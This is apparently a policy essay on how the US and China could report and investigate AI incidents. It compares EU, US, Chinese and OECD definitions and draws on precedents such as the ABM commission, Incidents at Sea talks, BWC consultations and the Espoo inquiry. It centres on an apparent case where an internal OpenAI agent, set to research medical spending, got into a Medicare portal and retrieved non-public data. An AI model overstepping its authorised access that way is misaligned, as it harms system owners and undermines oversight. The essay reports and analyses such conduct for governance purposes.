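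The OECD also runs a monitor that applies its definitions to news stories. When ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex went down around the world in July 2026, the monitor's entry, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), described the outage as an AI system malfunction that did not itself cause the kind of harm the framework defines. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) recorded no harm beyond inconvenience from an earlier failure that stopped users from uploading files for about four hours. Both were fairly easy cases, and because the monitor works from press reports, it cannot classify an incident that only the developer knows about.

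The United States belongs to the OECD, but China does not and might resist definitions it had no part in writing. The two governments could still borrow the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards without adopting the rest of its framework. They would have to decide whether hazards must be reported, since the OECD's definitions create no duty to report.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

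The best-documented example of a developer making the first decision in practice comes from Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents tabled in parliament, which cover both sides of the case.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, gets into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieves public and non-public data |
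| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past evaluation and training runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a weakness |

OpenAI sent its message to an inbox where members of the public can report security problems. The email said the company had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or kept access. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

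At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age, he said it had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not written. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that companies can currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

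No Australian law required a report specifically because an AI agent was involved. But suppose each definition above had applied to the portal.

| Definition | Reportable? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Probably not | No known serious harm, and no sign of access to personal data |
| EU code of practice | Arguably | It gives a time limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks that involve the model |
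| California, and New York's final law | Probably not | Nobody was hurt, and no published evidence shows that the model deceived OpenAI |
| New York's bill of June 2025 | Arguably | The model acted on its own, but the episode would also have to show an increased risk of critical harm |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Probably not | No published figure for lost data or money comes near the set levels |
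| OECD | A hazard, probably not an incident | It could plausibly have led to harm |

California's answer already matters in practice. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, and SB 53 was already in force in June. Judging by the public facts, OpenAI's agent could break into a foreign government's system without the company having to notify California.

### Where the definitions disagree

Most of these answers depend on whether the law counts near misses. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy but still serious. The agent seems to have done little damage, but the same behaviour in a system that held prescriptions or hospital records could have done a great deal. Aviation rules cover near misses by requiring governments to report serious incidents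 such as near collisions. In most cases, the EU, California and New York require a report only after harm has occurred, so their authorities may not hear about the warnings that came before it.

Some definitions also depend on whether the model was still in testing. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The EU AI Act's duties apply to providers that place a general-purpose model on the European market. A recital to the Act, which explains the law but is not binding, suggests that these duties may not cover a model used only internally if it is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. According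 to Bot Mutiny, other experts dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all.

California's law covers internal models more clearly, although its category for deception excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. This exclusion is sensible because developers try to make models misbehave under controlled conditions, and they would run fewer of these tests if they had to report every time a model misbehaved. But the exclusion should not apply when the effects extend beyond the laboratory. It should not cover the intrusion into Services Australia's portal, for example, even if OpenAI regarded the run as a test.

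OpenAI has said that the access was unintentional. That would not exclude the incident from the EU, OECD or Chinese definitions, which depend on what happened rather than on intent. Kwon told the inquiry that other people might deliberately use agents to do what this one did by accident. If a channel covered only accidents, a government would have to establish intent before it could say whether the channel applied. A channel that covered every unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent would let the two governments exchange a notice before arguing about intent.

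The hardest question is probably whether loss of control should count by itself. California's law counts it only if it causes death or injury, and counts deception only if the developer was deceived and there is evidence of greater catastrophic risk. Neither category would cover an agent that openly ignored its limits and hurt nobody. Recommendation 3 of Australia's review is broader. It asks the government to consider mandatory reporting with time limits, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. "Misaligned" describes an AI system that acts in ways its developers or users did not intend. That would clearly cover the Medicare portal incident, but it could also cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction to answer briefly. Without a further condition, such as contact with a system outside the company, companies would send the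 regulator too many reports to handle.

The portal case also shows how much depends on when the reporting period starts. If the incident had been reportable and OpenAI had become aware of it on 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have run out on 15 August, the EU code's five days on 17 August, and California's 15 days on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after its security team recorded the incident. But the intrusion happened 54 days before that record, and none of these deadlines would have covered that time. A shorter deadline would have cut at most four weeks from the twelve between the intrusion and OpenAI's message.

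### What a government cannot pass on

Suppose that the portal had belonged to a Chinese health agency and that the US–China channel required notice of every unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent. OpenAI's security team records the incident in August. California's law does not require a report, because nobody was hurt. Even if it did, the report would go to a state emergency office, which may, but need not, pass it to the federal government. The US government could therefore honestly tell China that it knew of no incident to report.

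Federal rules would not fill the gap. Two bills that might have, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress, according to Lee and Hedlin. Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. The bills may have a better chance there. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times article summarised by Uuk. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the administration and leading AI companies, commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, but Lee and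 Hedlin point out that it is not a regulator, so other bodies would have to turn its proposals into binding rules.

Beijing would have a similar problem if a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital. The company's own network would be unharmed, so the cybersecurity measures would probably not require it to report. Lee and Hedlin also describe Chinese AI oversight as split among the CAC, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission and other bodies. A report that reached one of them might not reach the officials who run the channel.

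Under China's rules, Beijing would therefore learn more about attacks on Chinese networks than about attacks by Chinese companies' agents, but the channel needs information about the attacks by agents. A broader treaty definition would not help by itself, because in practice the channel's scope will usually be set by whichever definition is narrower, the treaty's or domestic law's.

Developers can also warn victims directly, without waiting for either government. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Direct warnings can be faster than diplomacy, and they reach people who can fix the weakness. But they depend on the company's goodwill and on someone reading the email.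 In the Medicare case, about a day and a half passed before anyone read it.

Australia plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create the domestic reporting duty it lacks. On 10 November, Albanese announced mandatory reporting and a new regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The review had recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory scheme. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, according to Bot Mutiny.

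Two of the review's recommendations may also conflict. Recommendation 4 suggests protections for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses, modelled on existing Australian rules that limit how agencies may use what companies tell them about a cyberattack. Such protections make reporting less risky. Recommendation 8 is that officials explore a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model they developed. If a company's own notice could become evidence for that offence, its lawyers would have a reason to delay sending it while they investigated further. The government could avoid this by barring prosecutors from using the notice itself but letting them gather the same facts elsewhere.

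## Joint inquiry by the parties

Even if a developer reports an incident promptly and its government passes the report on, the other government may not believe it. A joint inquiry lets the two governments examine the evidence together, but usually no outsider has a vote, so they resolve a disagreement only if one side persuades the other.

Some joint bodies are permanent, while others meet for a single dispute. The four below differ most in what happens if the parties still disagree after the inquiry.

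| Body | Who can raise a question | What each side must supply | Secrecy | If they still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (US–Soviet nuclear arms, from 1972) | Either side | Whatever it volunteers | Private unless both commissioners consent | No ruling |
| Incidents at Sea reviews (US–Soviet navies, from 1972) | Either navy | Information on incidents, through naval attachés | Closed meetings | They can raise it again at the next review |
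| Biological Weapons Convention consultations | Any member | A "specific and timely response" | Private in both cases so far | No finding without consensus |
| Dogger Bank commission (Britain and Russia, 1904–05) | Both governments together | Witnesses and evidence | Public hearings | Majority vote of five admirals |

### Private talks about missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about their first nuclear arms agreements, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Under the two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each side appointed a commissioner. The commissioners met at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session.

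Under the treaty, the commission was to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase let a government ask about something odd without accusing the other of a violation. The other side did not have to answer, because the treaty provided for sharing information only "on a voluntary basis".

Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union at least five. One American question concerned a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be operating during missile tests, although the treaty banned testing such radars "in an ABM mode". The activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it in 1975. The commissioners later agreed on what "in an ABM mode" meant. Their text, in FAS's *Standing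 Consultative Commission*, left any further ambiguities for the two sides to resolve "on a mutually acceptable basis".

The Americans also asked about new Soviet silos, which they feared would hold extra missiles. The Soviets replied that the silos were launch control posts, and later American intelligence supported this account.

Graybeal thought privacy had helped, because the two sides could clear up an ambiguous case before outsiders decided that somebody had broken the treaty. The commission could not publish its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed, but Graybeal told the senators that it could not stop the US government from releasing them. He also warned that every question reveals something about what the questioner can see, and said the Soviets should not be able to use the commission to collect intelligence.

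### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The commission had much less success with a large radar that the United States detected under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in July 1983. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that they would be of little use for a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was far inland and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviets did not dispute its location but said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. The United States disagreed about the purpose.

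The US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The newspaper also described a secret US report that concluded the radar could not track space launches. By the end of 1986 Soviet officials had acknowledged in internal papers that the radar contradicted the treaty, but Moscow kept to its explanation. In September 1987 it let three members of the US Congress look around the unfinished building, but the dispute continued.

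In August 1988 the two governments held the treaty's five-yearly review. By then neither side seems to have expected to persuade the other. Under draft instructions in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, the American delegation was to document the US position on the main disputes but not negotiate them. The review ended with the Soviets refusing to dismantle the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

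In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States complained that more than five years of requests, in the commission and elsewhere, had failed. It said new strategic arms agreements would be impossible while the radar stood, and it threatened to declare a material breach, a violation serious enough to give it legal grounds for leaving the treaty.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) notes that the commission could not impose sanctions. Pressure had to come from outside the commission, and that pressure made a Soviet admission harder. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face". A memo to Secretary of State George Shultz in the U.S. State Department records suggested a gentler way to resolve it. The Soviets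 would dismantle the radar but salvage some of their investment, and the two sides would issue a joint statement on the treaty.

The Soviet Union stopped construction in October 1988. In September 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told US Secretary of State James Baker that the site was an early-warning radar, put there for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). The next month, more than six years after the United States detected the radar, he publicly called it "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

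Graybeal advised in 1979 that governments should settle each compliance question on its merits, without tying it to another. The Krasnoyarsk dispute seems to have been settled more because of its link to the strategic arms talks than on its merits. Shevardnadze said that dismantling the station was "opening the way to the conclusion of the strategic arms agreement", according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Soviet politics had also changed a great deal under Mikhail Gorbachev, so American pressure may not fully explain the decision to dismantle it.

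The United States could wait because it could monitor the unfinished radar by satellite the whole time. A government that suspects a foreign AI agent of a past intrusion has nothing comparable to monitor.

### Yearly reviews between the navies

The same two governments had better results with incidents between their ships and aircraft. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, each navy promised to avoid collisions and not to simulate attacks on the other's ships. The agreement also provided for an annual meeting to review how it was working, according to FAS.

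The meetings continued even when relations were very bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the USS Harlan County to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the agreement six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that American officials considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

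In 1983 US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, his officers raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the US Navy also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. This is one side's account, but Lehman wanted a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet Union and had no obvious reason to flatter the Soviets.

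The navies' task was easier because crews on both sides had usually seen the incident and often photographed it. The officers who met to discuss it also understood one another's work, and they could change a practice without anyone admitting a violation.

The two navies did all this without agreeing on exactly what the agreement prohibited. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans preferred general rules of conduct. The U.S. Naval Institute described the question as still unresolved 45 years later, though the navies had met as recently as July 2017. Two parties can evidently settle many cases without agreeing on a definition, as long as they keep meeting.

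The United States and China signed their own maritime consultation agreement in January 1998, according to FAS. It has proved easier to interrupt. China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" about AI. The suspension of the maritime talks suggests that China might also suspend AI meetings when relations worsen, which is when an incident would be most dangerous.

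### Insects over Cuba

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about any problem, and any member can request a formal meeting of all members. The meeting must open within 60 days of the request, according to *Treaties are like roses* (2022), an article by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders in The Trench. Only Cuba and Russia have requested such a meeting.

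In December 1996 Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that eats crops, in the province of Matanzas. They accused the United States of releasing the insects from a government aircraft that had crossed the island in October. The United States replied that the pilot had used a smoke generator to mark his position for a Cuban airliner below him.

Some members doubted that the convention covered insects. It clearly covers microbes and toxins, but it does not mention infestation, which a British draft of 1969 had included. These members agreed to hear Cuba "without prejudice" to that question, and the US delegation said the meeting was not "a gathering to define the convention". Hearing Cuba before settling the question was a sensible way to start, much like sending a provisional notice.

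The formal meeting took place in August 1997. Cuba and the United States had only one of its three days to argue their cases. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions, the United States opposed this, and the meeting took no action. According to a news report reproduced by FAS, the chairman, British ambassador Ian Soutar, said an aircraft had certainly crossed Cuba and insects had certainly infested part of the country, but the meeting could not establish a causal link.

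Members disagreed about whether they had finished consulting. According to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some thought questions remained open, while others thought holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. Twelve states sent in further observations. In December Soutar wrote to all members that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion".

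Zanders (2023) argues in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* that more time would not have helped, because any conclusion needed the consent of both Cuba and the United States. Neither country had asked for independent genetic tests to find out where the insects came from. Still, Zanders credits the meeting with managing the conflict, since the two governments more or less agreed to disagree and dropped the matter.

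### Russia's complaint of 2022

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia accused the United States of funding biological weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, whether the work was a violation depended largely on its purpose, because the Biological Weapons Convention permits work with dangerous microbes for peaceful reasons such as preventing disease.

Russia consulted little before it called the formal meeting. On 13 June it sent Washington a list of questions and asked for answers within ten days. The United States replied that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and promised to respond within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia refused and triggered the formal procedure on 29 June.

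Eighty-nine members took part in the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting, which was held in private and without summary records, according to its *Final report* (2022). They heard Russia's presentation and the American and Ukrainian replies but reached no consensus on the outcome. Eight states gave Russia limited support and more than 40 rejected its allegations, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. The meeting could not adopt the majority's view as a finding because Russia had to agree to any conclusion.

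Russia then asked the UN Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Two members voted for it, three voted against, and ten abstained. Zanders also points out that Russia kept adding allegations, so the United States and Ukraine could never finish answering them.

Requiring consensus protects a state from a hostile majority, but it also protects a government that makes a false accusation. If a US–China group worked this way, either country could keep an allegation open indefinitely by refusing to accept any answer.

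### Thirteen years of contaminated meat

An accused government can also use a joint procedure to defend a false account. In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. In March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States asked whether the anthrax had come from a military laboratory in the city. Soviet officials answered that people had eaten meat from infected animals. If that was true, the outbreak was a domestic health problem and the convention did not apply.

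The story was plausible, since people do catch anthrax from livestock. Soviet doctors presented it to scientists in the United States in 1988, and some found it convincing. The Soviet government let no foreign investigators into the city. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, finally said that the military had caused the outbreak.

A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then visited the city, interviewed victims' families and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, and animals had died farther along the same line. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples showing that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team published its results in 1994.

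Meselson's team did not need to enter the laboratory to draw its map. Investigators with access to families, hospitals and weather records could probably have done the same work within months of the outbreak. Neighbouring countries could measure the fallout from Chernobyl themselves, but the evidence from Sverdlovsk stayed inside the Soviet Union, so a false account lasted 13 years.

### Admirals from other countries

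On the night of 21 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank, a shallow area of the North Sea. They sank one boat and killed two fishermen. The Russian officers said they had seen Japanese torpedo boats among the trawlers, and many people in Britain called for war.

With French encouragement, Britain and Russia agreed to set up a commission of inquiry, a procedure from the Hague Convention of 1899. They did so even though the procedure was meant for disputes of fact that touched neither honour nor vital interests, a description that did not fit this dispute well. They also widened the procedure by asking the commission to say who was responsible and how much blame they deserved.

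Britain, Russia, France and the United States each provided an admiral, and the four chose a fifth from Austria-Hungary. Russia left several officers behind in Spain to give evidence while its fleet sailed on. The commission reported on 26 February 1905, about four months after the shooting. A majority found, with the Russian member disagreeing, that no torpedo boats had been present and that the Russian commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, had not been justified in opening fire. But the commissioners added that their findings did not discredit Rozhestvensky's military ability or humanity. Russia paid about £65,000 in compensation.

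The three admirals from other countries made a finding possible without Russia's consent. They may also have made the finding easier to accept, since it came from fellow naval officers, including one from Russia's ally France. Under the rules of the Biological Weapons Convention meetings, the Russian member could have blocked any conclusion by objecting.

Britain and Russia had both agreed to the inquiry and each had a member on it, so it was still joint, unlike the commissions that one party can start alone under some later treaties. Russia could have refused to take part if it had preferred to leave the question open, but it was already losing one war and had good reason to avoid another.

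### When the parties reached an answer

The parties settled questions most easily when both could observe the facts. Naval crews on both sides saw the same near collision, and American satellites could check whether Soviet radar activity had stopped. The purpose of a facility was harder to observe, as with Krasnoyarsk and the Ukrainian laboratories.

How much a government had to concede also mattered. The navies and the missile commissioners often had to agree only to a private change of practice. In the Krasnoyarsk and Sverdlovsk cases, a government had to admit that it had misled others for years, and both admissions came after political change at home. A government could be willing to concede more when it had another interest at stake, as when Russia wanted to avoid war with Britain in 1904 or when Gorbachev wanted an arms treaty. Cuba and the United States had no such reason to compromise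 in 1997.

These few cases may give too pessimistic an impression, because secret talks that clear up a misunderstanding leave much less of a public record than a dispute over a radar.

### What the United States and China could examine together

Suppose American and Chinese engineers met after the hospital failure in Chengdu to compare the hospital's records with the developer's.

| Evidence | What it could help settle | What a government would probably refuse to show |
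|---|---|---|
| Times and network addresses, from both sides | Whether the agent's activity matches the intrusion | China: where its monitoring equipment is, and what else it records |
| Commands the agent sent | How the agent got in, and what it changed | United States: attack methods that still work elsewhere |
| The model's name and version | Whose system it was, and who else uses it | United States: the model's weights, and the abilities of unreleased models |
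| Instructions to the agent, and its written reasoning | Whether anyone ordered the intrusion | United States: customers' identities and any government work |
| The hospital's systems and patient files | How much harm the failure did | China: personal data and the design of the network |

The refusals would be reversed if a Chinese company's agent had broken into an American hospital.

The timeline is the best place to start, because both sides hold a copy of part of it and it gives away relatively little. Each side might suspect the other of editing its log to fit. They could prevent this with hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a piece of data and that change if anyone alters the data:

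1. Each side calculates a separate hash for every entry in its log, adding random data so that nobody can guess the contents.
2. They exchange the hashes before either sees the other's log.
3. They choose a period to compare, and each hands over its entries for that period with the random data.
4. Each recalculates the other's hashes to check that nothing has changed since the exchange.

If hundreds of the agent's actions matched the hospital's records to the second, it would be hard to deny that the agent was there. The hashes would not prove that a log was complete or accurate to begin with. A developer that deleted entries before the exchange would pass the check, though comparing its log with the hospital's copy might reveal the gaps.

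Identifying the model would be harder. The developer could name the version, and the group could give that version the same task in a copy of the hospital's network. But AI agents do not behave the same way every time, so a failure to repeat the intrusion would not rule the model out. A successful repeat would support the identification but would also show Chinese engineers what an American model can do. The United States might allow this test for a model already on sale, but probably not for an unreleased one.

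China would most want to know whether somebody had ordered the intrusion, because that would make it an attack rather than an accident. The developer could show the instructions for that one task with the customer's name removed. China might reasonably suspect that the customer was an American intelligence agency, and the US government would be unlikely to confirm or deny that about any customer. The group could then agree on when the agent entered the network and what it did there but still disagree about why it did so.

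That disagreement would not affect coverage if the agreement applied to every unauthorised intrusion, whatever the motive. The group could also examine the facts before anyone conceded that the agreement applied, as at the 1997 meeting. Regular meetings would help, because engineers who had already compared logs from minor incidents would not have to negotiate the method during a crisis. If the two governments could not agree, they could add specialists from other countries, as Britain and Russia did, but they would first have to find specialists whom both would allow to see the logs.

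## Determination by a neutral body

A neutral determination is a decision on coverage or facts by a person or body that neither side controls. Britain and Russia could bring in outside admirals over the Dogger Bank incident only because both agreed to it. Under some treaties, every party consents to a neutral determination in advance, so one party can start the procedure without the other's permission.

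### An inquiry that one country can start

The closest precedent is an environmental treaty, the 1991 Espoo Convention, which covers projects in one country that may harm the environment of another. The country planning such a project must notify its neighbours, assess the likely effects and consult those neighbours before it makes a final decision. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) is the convention's secretariat.

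For these duties to apply under UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), a project must belong to one of 22 groups of activities in Appendix I, which include oil refineries, nuclear power stations and large dams. It must also be likely to cause a "significant adverse transboundary impact".

The country planning the project applies both conditions first. Article 3(1) tells it to notify any country "which it considers may be an affected Party", which resembles the wording of a self-judging clause. But Article 3(7) lets a neighbour that received no notice challenge that judgment:

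1. The neighbour asks for information about a listed project that it expects to cause significant harm.
2. The two countries exchange enough information to discuss whether such harm is likely.
3. If they agree that it is, the convention applies.
4. If they cannot agree, either of them can send the question to an inquiry commission, unless they agree on another way to settle it.

Under Appendix IV, each country appoints a scientific or technical expert to the commission, and those two choose a third, who becomes president. The president cannot be a citizen or resident of either country, work for either, or have dealt with the matter before. The appendix sets no such conditions for the other two, so a government could appoint one of its own officials.

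If a government tries to block the inquiry by appointing nobody, the head of UNECE, its Executive Secretary, can make the missing appointments.

| If one country refuses to appoint an expert | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The country receives notice of the inquiry and should appoint its expert | 1 month |
| The Executive Secretary names the president, once the other country reports the refusal | Up to 2 months |
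| The president asks the country again | 1 month |
| The Executive Secretary appoints the missing expert | Up to 2 months |
| The commission gives its opinion | 2 months, plus an extension of up to 2 |

These time limits add up to about ten months, so refusing to appoint an expert can delay an inquiry by several months but cannot stop it.

Both countries must give the commission "all relevant documents, facilities and information" and help it call witnesses. The experts must protect confidential information. If one country does not take part, the other can ask the commission to finish without it. But the appendix sets no penalty for withholding a document, and Article 2(8) preserves national laws that protect commercial secrets and national security. A government could cite such a law to keep evidence from the experts.

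The commission decides by majority and includes any dissent in its opinion. Its task is "to advise" on whether significant harm is likely, and UNECE's plain-language guide also describes the result as an opinion. Under Article 3(7), the convention applies if the two countries agree that harm is likely, but the article does not say that it applies if the commission finds so. A government that rejected the finding would therefore be in a legal dispute about the treaty. Under Article 15, its neighbour could take the dispute to arbitration or the ICJ only if both countries had accepted the same procedure.

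The commission also cannot extend the list of projects. Two countries may agree to treat an unlisted project as listed, but neither can make the other do so. A country that wanted to avoid an inquiry could therefore claim its project was not of a listed type.

### The Bystroe Canal

Romania was the first country to test the procedure. The Danube delta lies mostly in Romania and partly in Ukraine, and its wetlands are a World Heritage Site. After the Soviet Union broke up, silt blocked large ships from Ukraine's channels, so they had to reach the river through Romania. Ukraine planned to dredge its own deep channel through the Bystroe, one of the river's mouths on the Black Sea.

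According to *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*, a chapter on environmental disputes along the Danube, Ukraine told Romania about the project in 2002 but did not supply the information that the convention requires. Ukraine finished its environmental assessment only after work had begun.

Ukraine claimed that the convention did not apply because the work was on Ukrainian territory, according to a diplomatic cable, US Embassy Bucharest's *Bystroe Canal* (2006). This was a weak reading of the text, since the convention covers projects on one country's territory that affect another country. The inquiry commission had to decide a narrower question of fact, whether the canal was likely to have a significant adverse impact across the border.

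On 10 July 2006 the three experts unanimously concluded that the first phase of the project was likely to cause significant harm and that the second phase was likely to cause more. They expected dredging to destroy floodplain habitats where fish spawn and birds nest, and the sediment it stirred up to affect fish downstream. Because the expert on Ukraine's side agreed, Ukraine could not easily dismiss the finding as biased.

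The inquiry took between 13 and 18 months, although Appendix IV allows only four. The length is uncertain because *Ukraine and Romania resolve 20-year dispute over Danube-Black Sea canal* (Euromaidan Press, 2023) dates the commission to January 2005, while a factsheet by the conservation group WWF dates it to June 2005. A working group later considered applying the time limits flexibly and having the secretariat support future commissions (UNECE, 2007).

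Romania expected the commission's finding to end the matter. Cosmin Dinescu, the Romanian official in charge of the dispute, told American diplomats that the finding was "compulsory and legally binding". But six days before it came out, the two foreign ministers had publicly agreed to take the commission's conclusions into account in good faith, which is less than a promise to follow them.

A Ukrainian dredger returned to the Bystroe Canal on 4 November 2006, according to *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) by the international commission that protects the Danube (ICPDR). In December 2007 Ukraine decided to go ahead with the second phase. In May 2008 the parties to the Espoo Convention found that Ukraine had broken its obligations and issued a formal caution that would take effect unless Ukraine stopped the work and reversed its decision. The caution took effect that October and was still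 in force in 2021, when the parties called continued dredging a further breach.

The two countries eventually moved closer. Ukraine passed a law on environmental assessment, and in November 2022 it signed an agreement with Romania on applying the convention to the areas they share. Ukrinform's *Ukraine, Romania sign deal on implementation of Espoo Convention* quotes the Ukrainian environment minister as saying this had taken 18 years. In May 2023 Ukraine sent Romania an environmental assessment for a new version of the canal, and Romania consulted its public, according to the convention's compliance body, the Espoo Committee.

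Euromaidan Press, relying largely on the same minister, reported in December 2023 that the dispute was over. Other pressures probably did more than the finding to end it. Russia's invasion had made the Danube ports far more important to Ukraine, and Ukraine was trying to join the European Union, which includes Romania.

The commission therefore failed to protect the wetlands but answered the scope question. Once three experts had found that harm was likely, the other parties could ask whether Ukraine was complying with the convention without judging the science themselves. A court might not have given as clear an answer. In a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the same river, the ICJ decided in 1997 that it did not need to say whose science was better founded. It told the two countries to negotiate, and they were still negotiating nearly 25 years later.

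### Deciding whether a chemical plant is covered

The *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents*, which UNECE countries adopted in 1992, has a similar procedure. It covers hazardous activities, such as storing large amounts of toxic chemicals, where an accident could harm another country. If two countries disagree about whether an activity is covered, Article 4(2) lets either send the question to an inquiry commission "for advice".

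The activity may be a plant that has been running for years without an accident, so the countries can settle whether it is covered before they need to warn each other of one. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise ask in advance whether a particular model or data centre is covered, so that they have one less question to argue about after an incident.

There is no well-known case of a country using this procedure, and it is unclear whether any has. The possibility of an inquiry may have encouraged neighbours to agree without one, or governments may prefer not to challenge each other about chemical plants.

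### The World Health Organization in January 2020

A standing official can decide much faster than a commission that governments have to assemble for each dispute. Under Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations, each country decides whether to notify WHO of an outbreak, but WHO's Director-General decides whether the outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern".

The Director-General first consults the country where the outbreak is happening. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the country cannot block a decision. The Director-General chooses an emergency committee from a roster of experts, and at least one member should be someone the affected country nominated. That country can present its views to the committee. The committee then advises the Director-General, who makes the decision.

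The committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly on whether to declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert, since the only choices were yes and no. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, did not declare an emergency. When the committee met again on 30 January, the number of confirmed cases had grown from about 580 to more than 7,800, and the virus had spread between people in several countries outside China. The committee recommended a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day.

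China presented information to the committee, but it is unclear whether China formally objected to the declaration, so the episode did not really test WHO's power to overrule a government. Tedros overruled his own advisers in July 2022, when he declared an emergency over mpox although nine of the committee's 15 members opposed it.

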